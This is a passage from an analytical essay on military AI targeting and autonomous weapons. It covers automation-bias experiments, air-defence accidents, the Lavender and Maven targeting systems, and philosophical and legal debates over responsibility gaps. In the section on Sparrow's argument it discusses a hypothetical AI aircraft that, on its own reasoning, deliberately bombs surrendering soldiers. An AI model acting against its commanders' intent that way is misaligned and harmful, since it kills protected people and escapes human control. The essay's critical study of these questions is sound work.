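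Command is stricter in other ways, because the commander must state a clear purpose and the machine must have been tested and certified for the kind of mission it receives. An officer who sent out a poorly tested weapon with an off-switch but no clear purpose might meet a simple requirement to be able to intervene, but would not be exercising meaningful human command. Hepworth and colleagues admit that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. This is a serious gap, because commanders give subordinates discretion partly because they trust them to understand what the commander would never want.

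Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight of a system's actions and the power to intervene in them. The objection that control defeats autonomy is strongest against this kind of control. In September, Singapore used the example of air defence to make a similar point about a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation.

Limits set in advance do not slow a weapon down. A Phalanx gun that may fire only at fast objects approaching its ship reacts as quickly as one with no limits. The ICRC's idea of control over effects is compatible with this kind of autonomy.

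The reply is weaker for a weapon that searches for its target. If the launcher could be anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres, restricting the munition to two of them protects nearly everyone but makes it nearly useless, because the launcher is probably elsewhere. Supporters of tight control have to accept that loss, on the grounds that an army should not strike in places it knows almost nothing about. The army could reduce the loss by letting the munition search the whole area but requiring it to report what it finds and wait for permission to attack. The munition then couldn't attack where the communications link was down, and the protection for civilians would depend on how carefully an operator checked each request.

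## Whether approving a machine's target amounts to control

An army that requires an operator to approve each attack by its munitions has put a person in the loop, but this does not ensure that the person controls the weapon. An operator who approves every request only delays each attack by a few seconds.

Approving a machine's target gives a person control if they would probably refuse a bad proposal. Suppose a screen shows a vehicle with the label "rocket launcher" and a match score of 94%, and an officer has to approve the strike. The officer needs some information besides the label. The camera image helps, but it may have caused the software to mislabel the vehicle, so a scout's report would be better. The officer also needs time to examine the information and enough skill to tell a launcher from a crane lorry.

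Finally, the officer must be free to refuse a target. If refusing brings an angry call from a superior and approving brings no questions, the officer will probably approve some doubtful ones.

Governments have a reason to keep a person in the process even if that person checks very little. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the machine decided more, and in every country it was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force. A human approver may therefore make a weapon more acceptable to the public without making its strikes more accurate.

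### Two accidents in air defence

In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. They fired because they believed the plane was descending to attack, although their Aegis system showed it climbing. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, which helps explain why they expected an attack.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected this output. They cite this as an example of the harm done by "algorithm aversion", the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable.

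SIPRI's account of the accident sounds more like an officer misreading the numbers on a screen than one overruling the machine's verdict. More trust in the machine would help an officer who had seen its verdict and dismissed it, but one who misread the altitude would probably benefit more from a better display. An arrow, for example, shows at a glance that an aircraft is climbing, whereas a changing number has to be compared with earlier readings.

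The Patriot accidents of 2003 were closer to the opposite failure. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles automatically. It also uses an "identification friend or foe" system, which sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer.

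Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the tracking and identification systems. Drawing on sources including a 2004 British Ministry of Defence report, they describe a complicated series of human and machine failures. An error in an automated decision aid started the series, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

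The default matters because an operator who works with automated settings needs a reason to depart from them, and may have to find it in the short time before a supposed missile arrives. The identification system may not provide one. If an aircraft does not answer the query, the operator cannot tell from the silence alone whether it is hostile or has a broken transponder.

It would be hard to prevent these accidents just by telling crews to trust their machines more, or to trust them less. More trust might have saved the airliner, but it would have made things worse in a Patriot battery. Crews need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach than general trust or suspicion.

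### What the experiments measured

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, as in the Patriot case, "automation bias". Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in 2022 with 9,000 adults from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain, and published the final version of their study in 2024.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

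People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers and half the advice was wrong, so the advice would have matched a participant's first answer about half the time. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, people switched to the advised answer in roughly 46% of disagreements.

Background in AI made a modest difference. After adjusting for other characteristics, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because half the advice was correct.

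*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a harder and more emotional task. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

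The robot told participants that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

The participants were unsure of their own memories, had no feedback on who was right, and could not discover that the robot was guessing, so it would be unfair to call them careless. If the robot had been competent, giving way would often have been sensible. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting and that they did not recruit a specifically military sample. Their results are weaker evidence about real targeting than about what happens when people have nothing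 to check a machine against, which is a realistic problem.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test with 236 future army officers at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated young people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

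Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the civilians.

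This is encouraging, but military training may not have caused the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, before AI chatbots became common. They also averaged 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, while the cadets averaged 77%. None of the cadets was tired, under fire or working through hundreds of targets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust the more common problem. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total. The analysis has 516, which leaves little room for matching trials to have been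 excluded. Cadets who kept their answer in those trials were not rejecting the advice.

People seem warier when a machine offers moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. This wariness may not protect against bad targeting software, which usually presents its output as a fact about a vehicle or a person, not as a moral opinion. People may also be influenced in ways they don't report.

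*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. If the same happens to intelligence analysts, someone who has spent months approving a program's targets may no longer be an independent check on it, even when assessing targets without it.

### Lavender

The best-known account of hasty approval is *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published with the Israeli outlet Local Call. It relied mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender as a program that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of them said the program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

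The officers said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets about two weeks into the war. The staff found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its general use. From then on, the officers said, their superiors expected them to treat its output almost as an order. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each supposed junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

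Checking a target's sex could reveal some errors, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks, but not when the machine had mistaken a civilian man for a militant. The officers described several such cases, including a policeman whose communication patterns resembled a militant's and a man using a phone that had belonged to a militant. Spending 20 minutes on the same check instead of 20 seconds would hardly have helped.

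The 90% figure is also less informative than it sounds. It measured links to Hamas, which is both an armed group and a political organisation with civilian employees. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers. One officer said the army lowered the score required for an attack on days when it ran short of targets. A sample taken before the threshold was lowered could not show the program's error rate afterwards.

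The same officer said superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. If this is accurate, the officers lacked independent information, time and real freedom to refuse. They may have been capable of judging the evidence, but the procedure did not require them to look at it.

The Israeli army rejects this account of what Lavender does and how carefully officers check its output, but confirms that they use Lavender. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the army called it "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one, and said that analysts must independently verify every target.

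Besides the accounts of unnamed officers, the evidence against the denial includes a recording, obtained by +972 Magazine, of a 2023 lecture by the commander of a military data science centre. He described software that ranks people by their similarity to known militants and said that his unit had used it in May 2021. He added that people set the threshold and make the final decision. The recording makes it hard to believe that the army had no such predictive tool, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each target in 2023.

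Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post report, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They believe Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders exercised some control by setting that level, but the person approving an individual strike may have added none. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

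Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst who checks a target against the same data may repeat its errors, even in a careful review.

### Targets per hour in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets and ways to attack them. At the time, Maven included Anthropic's language model, Claude, so that users could ask the system questions in ordinary language.

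Little about Maven's part in the attacks is on the record. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* quotes Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, telling Bloomberg that AI helps soldiers "make smarter decisions faster". Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) presents Maven's central role as an assumption and reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance. Neither account establishes how many of Maven's proposals people rejected or how long they spent on each.

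The pace of the strikes is better documented. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

These figures limit how much time people could have spent on each target:

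seconds per target = 3,600 × reviewers on duty ÷ targets per hour

The number of reviewers is unknown, so the table shows the result for one reviewer and for ten, working without a break. The last row uses the goal, described by NDTV, of identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour.

| Pace | Targets per hour | One reviewer | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 a day | 12.5 | 4 min 48 s | 48 min |
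| 500 a day | 20.8 | 2 min 53 s | 28 min 48 s |
| 1,000 a day | 41.7 | 1 min 26 s | 14 min 24 s |
| 1,000 an hour | 1,000 | 3.6 s | 36 s |

Fourteen minutes may be enough to assess an isolated radar station but not a flat in an occupied building. If one person checks the intelligence, then another checks the law and a third the likely civilian harm, each has less than five minutes on average.

Reviewers also spend time on the proposals they reject. To strike 1,000 targets in a day while rejecting one proposal in five, the ten reviewers would have to examine 1,250 proposals, which leaves about 11 and a half minutes for each. A commander who sets a daily quota of strikes therefore penalises careful reviewers, because every refusal leaves them with another proposal to examine.

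The calculation does not show that the reviews in Iran were hasty. Planners probably selected many of the first day's targets long before the war, and a missile base that analysts had studied for months might need only a quick final check. The limit applies more directly to targets that people found and approved during the fighting. Former officials suggested to O'Connor that by then the people behind the systems may have been unable to keep up.

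Software can also shorten reviews by reducing the number of reviewers. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in a US Army unit using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the larger staff's work was presumably routine, but some of them might have noticed a mistake while doing it.

The campaign's deadliest known mistake may have been of that kind. According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit a primary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 165 people, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. Unnamed sources blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images showed that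 the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer may be right, but these early reports do not establish that AI selected the school, and old coordinates can also mislead a person using a paper map. If the sources are correct, a reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated record would have approved it, while one with a recent photograph and a few minutes to study it might have seen the school's brightly painted walls.

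Supporters of AI targeting can reply that better analysis should reduce such mistakes, but there is little evidence for this so far. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the US military introduced Maven, but this alone does not show that the software was responsible, since the kind or number of strikes may also have changed.

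### How to make refusal possible

Supervision sometimes works. Stanislav Petrov expected a real attack to be much larger than the one Soviet satellites reported, which gave him a reason independent of the satellites to doubt their warning. In the easier rounds, the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. In both cases people could check the machine's answer, and the procedure did not oblige them to accept it.

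Training can help people use such checks, though the West Point results are only suggestive. Training cannot do much about a bad procedure. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army tells its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are the organisation's fault and not the result of operator bias.

Accurate software may make the training harder to maintain. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Somebody who has checked 200 correct proposals in a row will probably look less carefully at the next. An officer quoted by +972 Magazine similarly said that staff checked Lavender's output more thoroughly at first and relaxed once it seemed to be right most of the time.

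Another common proposal is to show on the screen how uncertain the software is. A confidence score of 60% should prompt more care than one of 95%, but only if the scores are accurate where the weapon is being used, and they may not be for unfamiliar vehicles. Explanations of the software's output are not a reliable solution either. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that make people verify the output independently work better.

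Holbrook and colleagues suggest delaying the machine's recommendation so that people think first, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced excessive trust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in both the aircraft test and the robot experiments gave their own answer before they received advice, and many still abandoned that answer. Making an officer decide first probably helps only if the officer has good enough evidence to defend that decision.

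A second reviewer can catch some of what the first one misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and each reviewer catches half of the errors they see. The first reviewer leaves 50, and the second leaves 25 if the two make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer sees the same picture and knows that a colleague has already approved it, they might catch only five of the remaining 50. Giving the second reviewer different evidence and hiding the first decision would be better.

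Slowing down is the simplest remedy, and for many targets the delay would matter little. An army could reserve quick approvals for targets that are about to move or fire, such as mobile missile launchers, and take longer over the rest, such as headquarters buildings. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in about 46 days. That is slow for an army at war but possible, so if the 20-second check happened as the officers described, it was a choice about priorities.

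Anyone who looks at one target at a time will miss some errors, such as old coordinates from a database that nobody has updated for years. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause would give investigators a chance to find the old coordinates before they were used in another strike. It would also give the enemy time to recover, so commanders would need a clear definition of "grave" and would probably try to limit the pause to the system or database involved.

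An army can test whether its reviewers control which targets are attacked. Airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures to check whether screeners notice them. A targeting cell could likewise insert false targets, such as a school recorded as a barracks, and stop any that reviewers approve from reaching a weapon. The test would need to keep the normal pace of work, evidence and pressure from superiors. If reviewers reject most of the false targets without also rejecting most of the real ones, their approval is a form of control. If they approve nearly everything, it is a formality, and the people who chose the data, the threshold and the pace mostly determine the targets.

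## Who answers for an attack that no person chose

When a weapon kills the wrong people, the obvious ones to blame are those who built it, set its limits and ordered its use. But if the weapon selected its own target, none of them decided to attack those people. Some philosophers think this would make it unfair to hold anyone responsible, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons.

### Machines that learn

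The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who answers for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He assumed that people are responsible only for what they control, and that to have control they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. A manual passes control from maker to user by specifying what the machine will do. A user who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible, and Matthias would not blame the technician on Earth if a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars fell into a hole during a sandstorm and radio signals took 20 minutes to arrive.

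No manual can specify what a learning machine will do. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so its designers have to permit some errors. They may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but they could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

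He considered the reply that makers can supply statistics, for example that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He dismissed it too quickly, in a footnote, on the grounds that a statistic does not rule out errors. Johnson's point that people answer for the risks they take applies here too, since an officer who knows that a weapon picks the wrong target in 3% of attacks knows the risk of launching it.

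Few weapons learn during a mission, and the targeting software that SIPRI examined in 2017 could not. If engineers train a weapon's software on examples and then prevent further changes, they still cannot read its rules directly, but they can test the same version that the army will use.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagined an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft has a reason of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wants revenge for other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

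1. An army may use a weapon only if it is generally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unjust to hold the programmers responsible, because they could not predict or control what the weapon chose to do.
3. It would be unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible, because the officer's orders influenced the weapon's choice without determining it.
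4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. So armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow based the first premise on respect for the enemy. He thought that we treat people like vermin if we kill them and nobody accepts responsibility, and that their grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allowed for accidents, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

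For the fourth premise, he considered docking a robot's wages, imprisoning it or destroying it. He concluded that none of these would be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved us as a person's suffering does. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument, but the dispute hardly matters for a Harpy, which has no desires.

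The third premise holds only for a very unusual weapon. Sparrow agreed that if a weapon's "autonomy" only means that people cannot always predict its behaviour, using it is like firing long-range artillery. The commander accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow thought this was true of existing autonomous weapons. He was reluctant to say the same of future ones because their makers promise that smart weapons will be more reliable than dumb ones, which would be strange if autonomy only meant unpredictability. But a weapon can hit the right target more often than artillery does and still sometimes behave in ways its user did not predict.

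### Whether the machine decides anything

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) replied that if a weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and switching it off might even wrong it. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), which gives the full argument, Robillard calls it incoherent to imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them.

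Children seem to show that someone can make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. Few people would hold a ten-year-old with a rifle fully responsible for deciding to shoot. Sparrow compared robots to child soldiers for this reason, and expected robots to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) accept that the middle ground exists but deny that it excuses the adults. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody is fully responsible for his death. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to somebody who isn't competent to use it, even if they nearly are.

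By this reasoning, the officer who launches Sparrow's aircraft is responsible for the massacre even if the aircraft acts for reasons of its own. That seems right if there was any sign that the aircraft might do this. If years of testing had given no sign, the officer would be more like the boys' parents than like Kony.

### Who sets the tolerated error rate

Most real mistakes will be more ordinary than a robot's revenge. To work out who is responsible for them, Simpson and Müller compare a weapon to a bridge. Someone has to decide how reliable the bridge must be, for example that it should carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years. Simpson and Müller call this the "tolerance level". If a 7-ton lorry brings the bridge down, the driver is responsible. If it falls because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if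 it falls after rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

With weapons, governments would decide how many mistakes to tolerate, engineers would build to that limit, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions the limit was set for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. This undermines Sparrow's fifth premise, since he left out the officials who set the limit.

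Suppose everyone does their part and the permitted error rate is one civilian for every 100 combatants attacked. Simpson and Müller say nobody is to blame for the civilian's death. They admit this is a gap in blame, but think it acceptable if the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and the risk is as low as the technology allows. They compare the weapons to a dam that might burst but leaves the villagers below it safer than they were with natural floods.

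Unlike the villagers, the civilians live in another country and have no say over the government that sets the error rate. The comparison also depends on how often armies attack. If robots cut the risk to civilians in each attack by 30% but double the number of attacks, the total risk rises by 40%. Simpson and Müller treat the danger of more frequent wars as a separate and serious objection, but it also affects whether their first condition is met.

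Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. For them, the real problem is whether the level of risk is morally acceptable.

### What the commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, attacks Sparrow's third premise by defining control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

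- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a compound controls the bombing of that compound. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control the bombing of any particular target, since in a similar situation the weapon might have attacked another one or none. Himmelreich argues that this commander still controls the broader outcome that the weapon goes out and bombs either some target or none.

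Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two people at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but he is plainly responsible. Himmelreich thinks this is partly because the killer controls the broader outcome, that one or the other dies.

The cases differ more than Himmelreich allows. The killer's broader outcome includes a death whatever the machine does. The commander's broader outcome includes every possible result of the mission, so the commander controls it only by deciding whether to launch the weapon. That control is enough to make the commander responsible for taking the risk. How serious the responsibility is depends on how likely the bad results were and what the commander knew about them.

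Himmelreich largely accepts this, because a person can be "responsible", as he uses the word, without being to blame. If a mountain rescue fails and a ranger dies along with the injured climber, the person who ordered the attempt has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was right. A commander likewise has to answer for the choice to launch a weapon that might make mistakes. Since everyone knows that weapons make mistakes, Himmelreich thinks the commander can hardly claim that a mistake was unforeseeable.

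This would give Sparrow's grieving relatives some answer, because they could learn who launched the weapon, what that person knew and why they thought the risk was worth taking. Nobody would have chosen to kill their son, so nobody could explain that choice, but the same is true when a stray shell kills someone.

### Recent replies

A different response is to accept that responsibility gaps may exist but deny that they are a serious problem. Peter Königs took this position in 2022. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that autonomous robots would make decisions as human adults do but could not feel the consequences, a combination that most people would want to avoid.

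Who is right depends partly on the purpose of holding people responsible. If it is only to prevent the next mistake, a good investigation and a software repair may do as well as a trial. But victims often want more than that, such as an apology, which a repair doesn't seem to provide.

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) published an argument closer to Robillard's: politicians and commanders are morally responsible for using a weapon if they knew, or should have known, that its results would be unpredictable. On this view, there is no moral gap even if there is a legal one. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise worries less about machines becoming moral agents than about commanders using them as an excuse to give up their own judgement.

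### Blame, guilt and compensation

The legal gap is easier to find than the moral one, because each kind of legal responsibility requires something that an autonomous weapon may remove.

Criminal guilt usually requires a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, though the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians. An officer who carelessly but honestly believed that a weapon would hit only tanks probably did not intend to attack a bus. National law may allow lesser charges, such as negligent killing or neglect of duty.

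IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law already has doctrines for people who commit crimes by directing others. These doctrines help when someone deliberately uses a weapon to commit a crime, but they are less useful when everyone wanted its attacks to be lawful.

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes it as a model for defining meaningful human control. But the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. An operator's superior may be liable if the operator deliberately sends a weapon against a village, but if the weapon attacks the village by mistake, there may be no crime to hold the superior liable for.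 Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) adds that dividing decisions among developers, operators and a machine obscures the chain of command on which the doctrine relies.

A state can be liable even if no individual is found guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. But someone still has to establish a violation. The rule of precautions requires feasible care, so the state may have broken no rule if its army took that care and the weapon failed anyway. Victims also have trouble finding a court to hear their claims. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from claims in Italian courts over killings by German forces in the Second World War.

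In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states pay for serious violations of IHL by their autonomous weapons, without proof that anyone was at fault. She called these violations "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation rather than punishment. Some countries already treat the keepers of dangerous animals in a similar way. Victims would not have to find out which engineer or officer had made the mistake, and states would have a financial reason to prevent unlawful strikes.

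Crootof's proposal that states pay compensation depends on courts being able to call a strike unlawful even when nobody intended it or was careless. They could do this by asking whether the strike would have been a violation if a soldier had knowingly chosen the target. A rich state might still treat the payments as a cost of war, and would probably resist any court with the power to order them. A court that orders compensation also doesn't judge any particular person, so the proposal works best alongside criminal law.

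### Three cases

**A commander ignores known limits.** A commander reads in test reports that a munition mistakes combine harvesters for self-propelled guns, sends it over farmland at harvest time anyway, and it kills a farmer. The commander is morally responsible for the death, because they knew the risk and could have waited or chosen another weapon. The state has almost certainly breached its duty to take precautions. A conviction for a war crime is less certain, because the commander did not want to hit a farmer and a court might require more than recklessness. Any gap in criminal liability comes from how states define the crime, and they could close it by making it an offence to launch a weapon recklessly outside its tested limits.

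**Nobody could have foreseen the fault.** A munition passes thorough tests, and a commander uses it as intended. Two harmless features of its software then interact in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, and the munition strikes a clinic. Nobody is to blame or guilty of a crime, and under present law the state may owe nothing. Himmelreich would still expect the commander to explain the decision to launch, but any weapon might go wrong, so launching one despite that general risk is not much of a fault.

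A gap in blame remains here. Robillard thinks it is harmless, since an ordinary missile can also fail in ways nobody could foresee. He is right that autonomy did not create this kind of gap, though it may make such cases more frequent and harder to distinguish from negligence. The excuse should work only once, because after investigators have found the fault, anyone who launches the same version is in the position of the first commander. Crootof's scheme would compensate the clinic's patients if a court treated the strike as unlawful.

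**Many people each contribute a little.** Suppose a munition wrongly accepts 0.1% of non-targets. Five teams, responsible for matters such as training data, image compression and the match threshold, then each make a change that raises the error rate by half. Each team considers its own change tolerable. The final rate is:

0.1% × 1.5⁵ ≈ 0.76%

The munition would now attack about 76 out of 10,000 non-targets instead of 10. The first team's change added 0.05 percentage points to this rate and the fifth team's added about 0.25, although both teams made the same proportional change. So a team's share of the harm depends partly on the order in which the teams happened to work.

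Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would spread the responsibility through the military hierarchy, and Robillard attributes cases like this to the blind spots of collective action rather than to the machine's autonomy. Both seem right in principle. Somebody should have measured the combined error rate, and if that was nobody's job, whoever organised the programme is at fault. In practice, investigators may not be able to establish who knew what, and no single contribution is likely to amount to a crime. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes separating gaps that concern knowledge from misalignments of control. That distinction suits this case, because there is plenty of fault but little chance of proving whose it is. State liability fits the case best, because all five teams were working for the same army or its suppliers.

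### Whether a declaration can close the gap

In 2019 the expert group in Geneva adopted the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to machines. This agrees with Sparrow's fourth premise, that the weapon itself cannot be blamed. He could accept the principle and still conclude that armies should not use these weapons, because the principle does not show that any particular person can fairly be blamed.

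In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines the more general idea that people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do.

A general who signs a declaration accepting the blame for a strike can be obliged to explain it, apologise for it and resign. The general also has less reason to complain of unfairness, having volunteered, than an officer who happened to be on duty. But signing does not give the general any control over the strike, and no decent criminal court would convict someone of a killing just because they had agreed to take the blame.

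The states' principle therefore closes the gap only where somebody was already at fault, as in the first case and, with good enough records, the third. It is still useful there, because a careless commander cannot escape responsibility by blaming the machine. In the clinic case, states can use the principle to say that a human is responsible, but that does not make anyone to blame. States could do more for the patients' families by naming the officer who must explain each launch, preserving the weapon's records and agreeing to pay compensation.

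## Whether a machine can be used within the law of war

The law's three rules on attack (distinction, proportionality and precautions) exist to prevent unlawful deaths, whereas compensation comes only after a death. The rules bind people, so strictly speaking a machine can neither obey nor break them. But a commander who uses a machine can obey them if the machine and the limits on it produce the results the rules require. How hard this is depends largely on what the machine has to detect.

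### Distinction

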